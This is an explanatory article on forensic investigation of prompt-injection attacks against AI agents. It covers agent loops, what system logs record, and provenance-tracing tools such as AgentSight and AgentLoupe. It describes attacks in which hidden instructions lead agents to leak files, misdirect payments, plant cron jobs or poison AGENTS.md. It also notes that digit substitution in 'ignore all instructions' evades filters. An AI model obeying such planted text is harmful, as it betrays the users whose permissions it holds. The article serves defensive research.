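# Forensic investigation of attacks that work through an AI model's reasoning

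## How AI agents work and what security logs record

Digital forensics uses scientific methods to find, collect and interpret computer data after an event, while keeping the data unaltered and accounting for everyone who has handled it. Courts rely on it, as do security teams that need to know how an intruder got in and what they took. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques*, a 2006 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the evidence into files, operating systems, network traffic and applications. Much of the field developed around attacks in which someone breaks into a machine or runs hostile software on it.

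An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out, in a repeating loop. An attacker who can put text where the model will process it, such as in an email or on a web page, can sometimes steer the agent into doing harm with permissions its owner granted for ordinary work. The attacker needs no malware or stolen password. Afterwards, an investigator has to find the text and trace how it led to an action.

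### The agent loop

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework of tools that act on the computer, and a control loop that manages communication between them. The model only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it reads files, sends messages and runs commands.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good example because its code is public and one of its engineers has described its loop in detail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software. Codex puts this request at the end of a much longer text, which it then sends to the model. The text before the request contains general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses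 a command may access), any standing instructions from the developer or user, and the name of the current folder.

All of this goes into the context window, the full text given to the model for one response: instructions, user request, retrieved documents, tool results and memory. The term also means the maximum size of that text, measured in tokens, which are the word fragments a model processes.

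The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the loop, or produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run an action. For the diagram, the model starts with a tool call that contains the tool name `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (print the contents of that file) and an identifier. Codex runs the command, attaches the same identifier to the output, adds both the call and the output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. The context window now includes the README, so the model can produce another tool call, perhaps one that edits the file. The cycle repeats until the model writes its message to the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

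Codex resends the full history each time rather than relying on OpenAI's server to remember it, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A sentence that entered the context window at the third step is still there at the fortieth, and can still affect what the model does, unless Codex has compacted the history. Codex does this when the text grows too long, replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list. According to Bolin, that list includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of what came before. An investigator examining the user's computer cannot read this item.

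Many agents also save an agent transcript, the agent software's record of messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and found transcripts in which every tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. These transcripts can also contain a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, or the provider's summary of that text.

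Agent memory is text or data that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. In OpenClaw, it consists mostly of plain text files. The software inserts one curated file, `MEMORY.md`, into the model's instructions, and the agent has a standing instruction to read the two most recent daily notes when a session starts. Text stored last week can therefore affect what the agent does today, which gives attackers a reason to plant instructions in memory.

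Agents also differ in where they run. Codex CLI runs commands on the user's machine and contacts OpenAI's servers only for the model's responses. OpenAI also offers a hosted version, Codex Cloud. When an agent is hosted, the loop and the tools run on the provider's computers, and the customer sees only the records the provider chooses to make available.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no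 access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software passes the line to the model.

Language models lack the separation between commands and data that programmers have used for years to prevent SQL injection, a similar-looking attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, and all it does with that sequence is predict what comes next. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect injections, the same layers of the network process the entire sequence, regardless of how trustworthy each source is.

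Developers label the parts of a prompt to indicate how much weight each should have. Codex, for example, gives each item in its opening prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). Model makers train their models to respect such rankings, which helps, but labels influence the model's prediction without restricting it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

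David C goes further and argues that there may never be a complete fix, because a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Repairing the flaw can fix ordinary software, but in this view a model stays confusable because of how it is built. Protection can still come from outside the model. Fixed rules in the surrounding software can refuse a tool call regardless of the model's output, and developers can give an agent that processes strangers' email no tools that a stranger should not control.

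In a hypothetical attack, an employee asks an agent on a laptop to summarise the week's email from suppliers. One message contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any assistant that processes it to reply with the customer list attached. The agent fetches the mail, opens `customers.xlsx` and sends the reply, using a tool call for each step and the employee's account throughout. The causal chain of such an incident is the sequence from the attacker's text, through the model's choice, to the harmful action and its effects.

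Finding the white line in the mailbox would not establish that chain. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds, because an input can contain a planted instruction that the model never follows. The employee might instead have asked for the customer list to be sent, or the model might have misread an innocent message.

### What the system-level logs contain

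A system-level log is a record that the operating system or a security product keeps of processes (running programs), files, network connections or account activity. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance that cyber security agencies from several countries issued jointly in 2025, lists the events most worth collecting. A security team uses a SIEM (security information and event management) platform to gather and search logs from many machines.

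Operating system audit logs record a program's actions most directly. To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system. Auditing software can record each request along with the time, the process and the account. On Linux, `execve` runs a program, `openat2` opens a file and `connect` starts a network connection. Windows logs event 4688 when a process starts and event 4689 when it ends, and an administrator can turn on a setting that adds the full command line to event 4688.

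Organisations rarely keep everything, because the volume is enormous. For file access on Linux machines, the joint guidance prioritises unsuccessful unauthorised attempts. For Amazon's cloud storage, it recommends forwarding only the errors from `GetObject`, the request that fetches a stored file. These are priorities for central collection, and an organisation can record more. If it doesn't, it might have no central record of a permitted program opening a permitted file, which is what the agent did with the customer list.

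Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches a computer's processes, files and connections for signs of attack. It draws on much of the same activity as the audit log but assembles it into a continuous history and raises alerts when a pattern suggests an attack. Microsoft says Defender for Endpoint collects process information, network activity, logins, and changes to files and the registry (the Windows settings database), and stores this data for six months so that an analyst can trace an attack back to its start. The joint guidance also lists recently run commands, scheduled tasks and domain name lookups among the data worth collecting from such products. On the employee's laptop, EDR software would probably record the agent's process, any programs it started and its connections.

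Network logs come from the equipment that traffic passes through. Firewalls record which connections they allowed or blocked. Routers can export flow records, which show which machines exchanged traffic, when and how much. Many companies route browsing through web proxies, which log the addresses that users request. Mail gateways log each message's sender, recipients, subject and attachment names. Most traffic is encrypted, so its contents don't appear in these logs unless the organisation runs equipment that decrypts it. In the invented case, the network logs would contain connections to the model provider and the mail service, and possibly the name `customers.xlsx` if the reply went through a mail gateway.

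Cloud and application audit logs record what an account did inside a service. The agencies list Amazon's CloudTrail, Microsoft 365's Unified Audit Log, the Gmail and Drive events in Google Workspace, and sign-in logs, including those for accounts that belong to software. The investigator would look for the reply in these logs and find it under the employee's name, because the agent was using the employee's account. According to the guidance, cloud logging may be off by default, some applications keep no log at all, and responsibility for logging depends on the type of service. A customer who rents bare infrastructure does a large part of the logging, while the provider is responsible for much of it when the service is finished software running on the provider's servers, such as a hosted agent.

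### Three questions, and the method of working backwards

Any incident investigation has to establish what happened, what caused it and who is responsible. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) similarly tells analysts to determine the sequence of events and which assets each event involved, look for root causes, and try to identify the threat actors who took part directly or indirectly.

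These questions need different kinds of evidence. A log entry can prove that a message left an account at 10:14, but showing why it was sent requires connecting that entry to earlier ones. Who is answerable also depends on what people knew and intended, and cases involving agents have more candidates than usual: whoever wrote the planted text, the user, the organisation that gave the agent its permissions, the developer of the agent software, and the provider of the model. Gruber and Hilgert regard comparing what the agent did with what the user "requested, knew, or intended" as central to such cases, and as a problem that is hard to resolve with current forensic understanding.

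For the question of cause, investigators have a well-established technique. They start from the effect that gave the attack away and follow the recorded events backwards. Suppose the customer list had leaked in the conventional manner, through a malicious attachment, and the logs held these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:01 | The mail program saves `invoice.doc` |
| 09:02 | The word processor opens `invoice.doc` |
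| 09:03 | The word processor starts a script interpreter |
| 09:04 | The interpreter downloads `update.exe` and starts it |
| 09:05 | The word processor opens `minutes.doc` |
| 09:06 | `update.exe` opens `customers.xlsx` |
| 09:07 | `update.exe` connects to an unknown address, which triggers an alert |

The investigator starts with `update.exe` at 09:07 and works up the table, keeping an event only if it could have affected something already under suspicion, early enough to matter. The opening of `customers.xlsx` stays because it supplied the data that the program may have sent out. The 09:05 entry is dropped because the word processor is under suspicion only for starting the interpreter at 09:03, and a document it opened two minutes later cannot have influenced that. The interpreter stays because it started `update.exe`, the word processor because it started the interpreter, and `invoice.doc`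 because the word processor had opened it by then. The trail ends at the mail program, where the attack came in.

The surviving entries form a provenance graph, whose nodes are things such as processes, files or messages and whose edges show how one could have influenced another, given the order of events. Software can build the graph automatically from millions of events, which spares the investigator most of the reading. If the word processor had opened forty documents before 09:03, all forty would remain in the graph, because the operating system's log records the program as a single unit and doesn't record which document made it start the interpreter. In the malware case, an investigator can usually identify the document by examining all of them. One, `invoice.doc`, contains a script with the command that downloads `update.exe`.

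## Why system logs do not show what caused the action

An investigator searching forty documents for a malicious script can usually rule out all but one. Searching is less conclusive when an AI agent has read the documents, because ordinary text in any of them might have influenced the model. Part of this difficulty is an old problem with provenance graphs. Researchers largely solved it for browsers and mail programs, but their solution doesn't work for agents.

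### Provenance graphs and dependency explosion

BackTracker, a 2003 tool, automated the method of working backwards through logged system calls. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the start of causal reconstruction from audit data. On one test machine that intruders had broken into, a day's log held about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program cut them to 9,825, and filtering out routine files and helper programs cut those to 28.

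Tracing an alarm back through system logs can turn up events that are not part of the attack. *MINOS* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) defines the goal of backward tracking as the set of events that are both causal ancestors of the event that raised the alarm and relevant to the attack. The recorded edges and times identify possible ancestors, but judging whether each one is relevant requires information that the edge may not contain.

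Some links also cannot appear in a graph of system calls. An intruder might steal a password, memorise it and log in with it a week later. BackTracker can trace the damage back to that login, but its graph has no edge from the login to the theft, because the only link between them was the intruder's memory.

A more common problem, which researchers call dependency explosion, occurs with programs that stay open for a long time. The graph treats each program as a single unit, so when a browser has been running all day, each file it saves can have hundreds of possible sources.

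*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a staged attack in which a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails over 29 minutes. One email was a phishing message. The user clicked its link, and Firefox downloaded a program that opened a backdoor. Tracing back from the backdoor led to Firefox, and from there to 225 network connections, only one of which was malicious. Timing did not help identify it, because the connection closest in time to the file's creation was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the moment Firefox saved the file.

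Lee and colleagues address this problem with execution partitioning. Long-running programs tend to spend their time in a loop that handles one event after another, and all 94 programs they examined had such a loop. Their tool, BEEP, finds the loop in the compiled program and marks in the log where each pass begins and ends. The graph can then have a node for each pass instead of one for the whole program. Work that begins in one pass sometimes continues in another, as when a browser tab queues a file for another thread to save, so BEEP also logs the memory accesses that connect them. In the Firefox case, the graph shrank from 354 edges to 23 and led to the right website and the right email.

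### Why an agent session collapses into one node

An agent also runs in a loop, with one pass for each response from the model. Partitioning its execution into these passes helps only if each pass deals with its own input. Codex resends the accumulated history each time, so the fortieth pass takes in what the previous thirty-nine produced.

Suppose an agent reads one document before each of its actions. The first action has one possible source, the second has two, and the *n*th has *n*. A session of *n* actions therefore has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible links between documents and actions, or 820 for forty actions. Marking the boundaries between the model's passes doesn't rule out any of these links, because every later pass includes the earlier text. Compacting the history may drop some of that text, but the operating system's log doesn't show which parts remain.

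The log doesn't show how the model chose its action. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the log on the user's machine might show the agent reading forty files, exchanging encrypted traffic with one service, and then acting. The agent sends text to the model and receives a tool call, but nothing in the log connects a particular sentence in the text to a particular argument in the call. Sardianos and colleagues write that influence through natural language has "no kernel-observable edge" (the kernel is the core of the operating system). An investigator working from system calls might as well draw the session as a single node, with everything the agent read on one side and everything it did on the other.

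*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a working security system that tracks sensitive data on Linux. Argus marks any process that opens a credential file and any process that then receives data from it. If one command reads a key and passes it to another that uploads it, Argus marks both. But a command's output also goes back to the agent, so once a command has read the key, Argus marks the agent and every command it starts for the rest of the session, including commands that have nothing to do with the key. This precaution is sensible because the model could copy the key into any of them. However, the mark no longer distinguishes the commands that contain the key from those that don't.

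Partitioning still works on the output side. An agent that runs commands usually starts a new process for each one, so the log records each command's files and connections separately. An investigator can often establish which command sent the data and exactly what it touched, without being able to identify the document that led to the command.

### Two histories with the same logs

Suppose a company's AI finance agent is asked to pay this month's bill from a printing firm. It opens the bill and pays £4,200 to account X. In history A, the bill lists account X, which belongs to the printing firm. In history B, the bill lists the firm's real account, Y, but someone has added an instruction in white type for any assistant that processes the bill to pay account X instead. The two files have the same name and length, and the model makes the same tool call at the same moment.

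| Record | History A: the bill honestly lists account X | History B: injected text names account X |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The agent's process opens `bill.pdf`, then connects to the model provider and the payment service | Same as A |
| Network | Encrypted traffic to the two services, with times and volumes | Same as A |
| Payment service | £4,200 to account X, on the finance assistant's authority | Same as A |
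| Agent transcript | The request, the text of the bill listing account X, and a tool call that pays X | The request, the text of the bill listing account Y with the added line about X, and a tool call that pays X |

No analysis of the first three records alone can tell A from B. Formally, let *L*(*h*) be the system-level logs from a history *h*, and let an analysis be any function *f* that takes only those logs as input.

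If *L*(A) = *L*(B), then *f*(*L*(A)) = *f*(*L*(B)).

Reporting an injection is therefore wrong in history A, and reporting no injection is wrong in history B. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because an analysis that reports an injection with probability *p* when given these logs is wrong with probability *p* in A and 1 − *p* in B. Since both histories lead to exactly these logs, examining them doesn't change the odds either. An investigator who thought beforehand that B was a hundred times less likely than A should still think so afterward.

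Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, apply the same form of argument to finding agents that employees run without approval. They call two programs behavioural twins if they start the same processes and make the same pattern of connections, but are different software or contact different services. A detector that uses only behaviour must treat an agent and its harmless twin alike. They call this statement trivial and say that is the point, because a cleverer rule using the same features would fail in the same way. In their small test on one workstation, two behavioural rules flagged every twin. A detector that also used the identity of the remote service flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

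Both arguments rely on the premise that the records are identical, which is their weak point. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and scripts differ in timing and volume, which a richer detector could use. Real bills also differ in length, and some logs include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A hash would make *L*(A) and *L*(B) different, so the formal claim would no longer apply. In practice this helps the investigator little, because only one of the histories happened and there is no second log to compare it with. The hash doesn't reveal the bill's text either. If someone kept a copy of the bill, the hash can confirm that it is the file the agent opened, but the evidence of what caused the action is in the bill, which isn't part of the logs.

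The bank could identify the owner of account X. A stranger's name would show that the payment went to the wrong person, but not why. For example, a thief could have forged a bill that openly listed account X, an old fraud that would also fool a human clerk. The agent would then have paid the account on the bill, as the user intended, without the model following any injected instruction. A complete, unaltered agent transcript distinguishes all of these possibilities because it includes the text of the bill.

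### Three gaps

When people say that security logs miss such attacks, they may mean that nobody recorded the event, that the record looks normal, or that an alert went off but nobody knows what triggered it. These are different failures, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

In the simplest case, records are missing, for example because an organisation doesn't log permitted file access. Periodic scans can also miss activity. Canale and Soulis's detector runs once an hour on Windows machines, and about one in three scans detected an agent that worked intermittently. It also missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows. Broader or more frequent logging can close these gaps.

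It would not help with the payment to account X, which the payment service recorded in full. The entry looks normal because the assistant had authority to make the payment. Investigators face the same problem when intruders use a machine's own administrative tools. Wang and colleagues give the example of PowerShell, a Windows command tool, creating a scheduled task. An administrator might do this for maintenance and an intruder to keep access, and the event can be structurally and statistically identical in both cases. With prompt injection, the attack can also look normal when it arrives. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that an injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls.

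Wang and colleagues try to supply the missing judgement with language models. One model argues that an event is malicious, another argues that it is innocent, and a third decides between them. Over 14 attack scenarios from public datasets, their system recovered on average 92% of what belonged to the attack, but about 36% of what it returned did not belong to it. This usefully narrows the search for an analyst with millions of events, but the method still needs context beyond the logs to distinguish cases whose logs are identical.

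A correct alert can also leave the investigator without an explanation. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors based on provenance graphs typically produce scores or suspicious fragments, which analysts must assemble into an account of what happened. It cites an industry survey that identified the effort this takes as a key obstacle to adoption. Giving the fragments to a language model can introduce errors. The paper found that published reports from OCR-APT, a system that does this, described routine monitoring commands as an attacker's reconnaissance. On one dataset, OCR-APT's final report assigned only 3 of 16 known signs of the attack to the correct stage.

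Investigators who trace an alert back to an agent may get no further than its process, which appears as a single node. They may not get even that far. *AgentLoupe* (2026) notes that attackers can route an action through the system's own persistence mechanisms, which cuts its link to the prompt. Adding detectors would produce more alerts but would not restore that link.

### When the effect gives the attack away

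A good objection is that to steal a file, an agent must at some point open it, contact a server or use an account, and conventional tools monitor all three. Kashyap and colleagues base Argus on this point. An attacker can replace some letters in "ignore all instructions" with digits, which gets the phrase past some commercial filters while the model can still interpret it. But the command that the model then issues needs the same system calls as it would if the phrase were spelled normally.

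In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested how much fixed rules about system calls can detect. They ran Codex on tasks that came with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when needed. Five of the skills contained malicious scripts: one each for stealing data, destroying data, disrupting the machine, installing malware and planting a backdoor. Each task ran five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without that instruction. The rules allowed reads and writes inside the agent's workspace and connections to the model provider. They raised an alert if, for example, a process contacted an unlisted host or made a destructive change outside the workspace.

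The agent carried out the planted behaviour in 18 of the 25 attack runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18 and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses came from the backdoor, whose script added an attacker's address to the project's settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent anything there, so the change stayed inside the permitted workspace and broke no rule.

System-level records can also be more informative than the agent transcript. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a script called `sync_cache.sh` stole the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. The transcript has only a single entry for the script, which finished without an error, but the system log shows that the script opened the key and connected to an outside server.

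Five scripts are a small sample, though, and the isolated workspace gave the rules a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden places, which an employee's laptop rarely has. Kashyap and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, with 126 scenarios, and got a more mixed result. Argus also does more than ordinary endpoint software. It captures the user's request, identifies which files and hosts the request covers, and queries a language model about doubtful operations.

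With Argus running, attacks that executed unusual commands, stole credentials or leaked diagnostics from a software build failed in at least 73.3% of scenarios for each of the four models tested. Attacks that worked through file contents, search results and web pages failed in between 20% and 46.7% of scenarios for three of the models. Agents routinely read files, run searches and make web requests, so the system calls gave Argus little evidence to distinguish these attacks from normal work.

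Even the better figures can overstate Argus's effect, because Kashyap and colleagues count an attack as defeated when the model itself refuses the injected instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% with Argus, but it had already resisted about 92% of the attacks without it. Argus's effect is clearer with GPT-5.1, which resisted almost no attacks by itself. Attacks on that model succeeded in 97.3% of scenarios without Argus and 38.9% with it.

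So the objection holds when the attacker needs the machine to do something unusual, such as run a strange shell command, connect to an unknown host or read a credential file the task doesn't need. It fails when the harm comes from ordinary work with a wrong value in it. Kashyap and colleagues say Argus's guarantees do not cover attacks that use only authorised operations, and the payment to account X would be one if the assistant was allowed to pay any account. A payment service might still hold a first payment to a new account for review, but that would check the effect, and the honest bill in history A would trigger it too.

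Detecting the action also does not show what caused it. An AgentSpy alert lists the rule, the system call and the process responsible, and it would list the same three if the user had deliberately asked the agent to upload the key.

Claims that endpoint tools are "blind" to agents often blur these points, and many come from people offering a replacement, either a product or a research prototype. Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentSight to connect model traffic with system events, call existing monitors "effectively blind". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a replacement that Uber built and uses on more than 7,200 machines. They argue that EDR software records an agent writing a file but not the prompt or reasoning behind it, which makes it impossible to tell an agent stealing credentials from one saving a configuration file.

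The point about missing prompts fits what conventional endpoint tools collect, but the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. Bühler and colleagues' rules used no prompts and caught the data theft every time the agent carried it out, and credential theft was among the attacks that Argus handled best. Having the prompts doesn't settle every case either. ADR collects prompts and reasoning, yet Uber's analysts classed 49% of the sessions it sent them for review as false positives, many of them complicated but harmless work.

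## Experiments that join model traffic to system events

To trace an incident from an attacker's text to a harmful action, an investigator needs the text the model received and a record of what the machine then did. An agent transcript may contain the text, but the agent software writes the transcript, so it may be incomplete, and an attacker who controls the agent may be able to alter it. The research tools AgentSight (August 2025) and AgentLoupe (October 2026) collect both kinds of record from outside the agent on Linux, using a kernel feature called eBPF.

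### Reading encrypted traffic with eBPF

eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's own code. Each program attaches to a chosen point in the kernel or in an application, and runs whenever execution reaches that point. It might copy the name of every file that a process opens, for example, and pass the names to ordinary software that stores them. An attachment to a kernel function is a kernel probe, and an attachment to an application's function is a user probe.

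A mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks every eBPF program before running it. It rejects a program unless it can verify that the program will always finish and stay within its permitted memory. According to *eBPF Documentation*, the project's own introduction, this check is for safety, not security, because it does not cover the program's purpose. A program that copies private messages can pass, so Linux normally lets only root (the administrator account) or specially privileged processes load eBPF programs.

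Agents encrypt their exchanges with a model provider. According to Pixie, a software monitoring project, the application encrypts its data before handing it to the kernel, so a kernel probe on network traffic would collect only encrypted bytes. Many applications leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL, passing outgoing text to a function called `SSL_write` and getting incoming text from `SSL_read`. User probes on these two functions can copy a request just before encryption and a response just after decryption. Debian's manual page *sslsniff(8)* describes a small tool that works this way and can also probe two other encryption libraries, GnuTLS and NSS.

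The copied request contains the context window as the agent sent it. For the payment to account X, it would include the text of the bill, so an investigator would not have to rely on the agent's own transcript.

The probes only work if they are attached to the right functions. In the documentation for AgentSight's current version, Zheng and colleagues explain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own copy of the encryption library built into its program file. A probe on the system's shared copy captures nothing from Claude Code, so AgentSight has to find the functions inside the program. It cannot do this for Cursor, an AI code editor, whose traffic also uses a format that AgentSight cannot turn into prompts and responses. It reads Cursor's saved session files instead, so the investigator again depends on the agent's own records.

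### How AgentSight links a response to an action

AgentSight's user probes copy the model traffic, while other probes record when a process starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events that come from the agent and its descendants, meaning the processes it started, the processes those started, and so on. Zheng and colleagues then use three signals to match each response from the model with the events that followed it:

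- **Process ancestry:** the event came from the agent or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event happened within a short window after the response, set at between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model responds with a tool call to run `make`, a program that compiles software. The agent starts `make` almost at once, and the command matches the response. Over the next minute, `make` starts dozens of compilers. These fall outside the time window, and their names may not appear in the response, but their ancestry leads back to `make`. Ancestry alone could not show which of the session's many responses started `make`, but time and arguments help identify it.

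AgentSight then gives the linked record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on an indirect prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project, whose README directed the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction. It read `/etc/passwd` (a list of the machine's user accounts) and sent the file to an outside server with a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured the attack from the page fetch to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. The second model reported an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

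An analyst can read 37 events in a few minutes, so the merging is useful in itself. But the experiment covered only one attack, and the researchers already knew the answer. They do not report how often the second model would flag a harmless session, and the false positives from Uber's ADR showed that this matters in practice. The paper's other two cases concern troubleshooting: an agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and a team of six coding agents that delayed one another by locking files.

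### A job that runs after the agent exits

*AgentLoupe* describes an attack in which the harmful action happens long after the agent has finished. The attack uses cron, the Linux scheduler, which runs commands at times listed in a table. At the attacker's request, the agent writes a script and adds an entry to the table that runs it every hour. An hour later, cron reads the table and starts a shell, which runs the script and opens a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the machine.

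Process ancestry fails here because cron started the shell, and cron is not a descendant of the agent. AgentSight's filter would discard the shell's events before any matching began. The time window fails too, because an hour's delay far exceeds 500 milliseconds. Widening the window to an hour would also link the response to everything else the agent did in that hour.

Matching arguments could still help an investigator working by hand. The model's response probably contained the script's path, and an ordinary audit log might show a shell running a script at that path an hour later. This is decent evidence, but it depends on the script keeping the same name. *AgentLoupe* makes the related objection that similar text is only an approximate sign that two records refer to the same file.

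A tool can avoid relying on file names by marking the file itself. On Linux, each file has an inode, an internal record that stays the same when the file is renamed. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks the agent's process, any file it writes and any process that later reads that file. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and a monitoring script that the agent had not started read it under its new name. The mark survived the renaming and reached the monitoring script's process.

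Cui and colleagues repeated the test 30 times with each of two versions of the tool on each of two machines, and it reconstructed the full chain all 120 times. Every run used the same prepared sequence, so the result shows that the tool works consistently but not how it would handle unfamiliar activity. Agent-Warden does not record prompts, so it could trace the cron attack to the agent but not to anything the model had received.

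### How AgentLoupe's labels travel

AgentLoupe combines this kind of marking with captured model traffic. Its mark is a number, called a label, which identifies where in the model traffic a chain of events began. The label travels as follows:

1. A user probe copies an outgoing request, and AgentLoupe recognises it as a prompt from keywords near its beginning. If the prompt starts a new request, AgentLoupe assigns a new label to the part of the program that sent it and to the encrypted connection.
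2. When a labelled process starts another process, the new one inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file's inode.
4. When a process later opens or runs that file, it receives the label, regardless of which program started it or how much time has passed.
5. When a labelled process makes a connection or sends data, the socket (the program's end of the connection) receives the label. A process that receives data from a labelled socket takes on the label in turn.

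In the cron attack, the script received the label when the agent wrote it. The label reappeared when the scheduler opened and ran the files, and then passed to the network connection. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five interactions with the model, and grouping them by label connected the shell to the session in which the agent wrote the script. As in AgentSight, a second language model examined the result. It identified both the scheduled job and the shell, and rated the attack's threat level at 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

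To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe gives each new user prompt a new label and records a pointer to the previous label. It also stops an older label from replacing a newer one and a label from one session from taking over another. It still records the transfers it blocks, so an analyst can follow them.

These pointers matter in the paper's other case, which involves `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents load when they start work. In one session, the agent added an instruction to the file to run a command whenever it received an ordinary request. The command only printed "hacked". In a later session, the agent loaded the file, received an ordinary request and ran the command.

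The log held 126 entries and covered five model interactions across the two sessions. AgentLoupe kept the sessions separate but linked them through the file. An analyst who began with the odd command could trace it back to the session that had written the instruction, although no process connected the two. The second model again assigned a threat level of 5, this time with a confidence of 0.90.

### How reliable the links are

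Both of AgentLoupe's cases demonstrate attacks that its developers chose. The developers have not measured how often the tool creates a false link or misses a real one. They list both measurements, along with tests on real attacks, as future work.

The published labelling rules could produce false links. Cron receives a label when it opens the altered table, and any other job it then starts could inherit that label, even an unrelated nightly backup. AgentLoupe lets users set labels to expire, which would reduce these errors but might also break the real links in an attack with a long delay. The `AGENTS.md` link could also mislead, because it shows that the later session opened the file but not whether the model followed the instruction.

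Tools can miss real links because programs can pass data in many ways. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden does not record changes made through memory mapping, which lets a program edit a file as if it were part of its own memory. The calls listed in *AgentLoupe* do not include memory mapping either. Agent-Warden's file marks also disappear when the machine restarts, and can disappear when the kernel runs short of memory. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in memory too, so a restart between the writing of a script and its first run would presumably break the chain unless the tool restored them.

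The claim that AgentLoupe succeeds where AgentSight fails is based on the tools' designs. The argument about cron is convincing because AgentSight's filter excludes processes outside the agent's family. But *AgentLoupe* lists comparisons of the tools on such cases, in the same environment, as future work. The only results it gives for both tools are running times, which the table shows beside the figures from AgentSight's own paper.

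| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, in AgentLoupe's test | AgentLoupe without label passing | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The percentages show how much longer each task took with the tool running. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without, while the AgentLoupe figures are averages over five runs. The original test used different software and a different machine, so its column is only roughly comparable with the others. The −0.1% means that compiling finished slightly faster with monitoring than without, so differences of a percentage point or two may be chance. Passing labels during compilation raised the figure from about zero to 7.7%, which is less likely to be chance.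 Compiling involves many system calls, and AgentLoupe has to process its labels on many of them.

A slowdown of this size might be acceptable on a developer's machine, but installing the tool there helps only if the agent runs on that machine. Customers of a hosted agent such as Codex Cloud cannot install probes on the provider's computers. Probes on a customer's laptop might capture traffic between the browser and the service, but not the requests to the model or the system calls that followed.

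The captured text can also have gaps. AgentLoupe keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured piece of traffic and flags anything it has cut. If a prompt is long, the missing part could include the attacker's text.

Even a complete capture doesn't show which part of the input produced the response. Zheng and colleagues write that their three signals "definitively establish causal relationships" between intentions and system operations. That claim is too strong for a method based partly on timing, and at best it applies to the step from the model's response to the action. In the README test, the model had probably received the user's request, the README and the web page by the time it produced the harmful command. AgentSight could link the command to the upload, but it didn't record what happened inside the model between the request and the response.

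The gap hardly matters in that test, because the agent sent the accounts file as the hidden instruction directed, and nothing about building a C project requires sending that file to a stranger. Suppose instead that a finance agent reads two emails, a genuine one from a manager and a planted one, both containing a request to pay the same supplier early, and the agent pays. A perfect capture would contain both emails and the tool call, but linking the tool call to the payment would not show which email caused it.

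AgentLoupe's cron case does not test this step, because the attacker's instruction was itself the request to the agent. The chain ends at that request, with no competing document to rule out.

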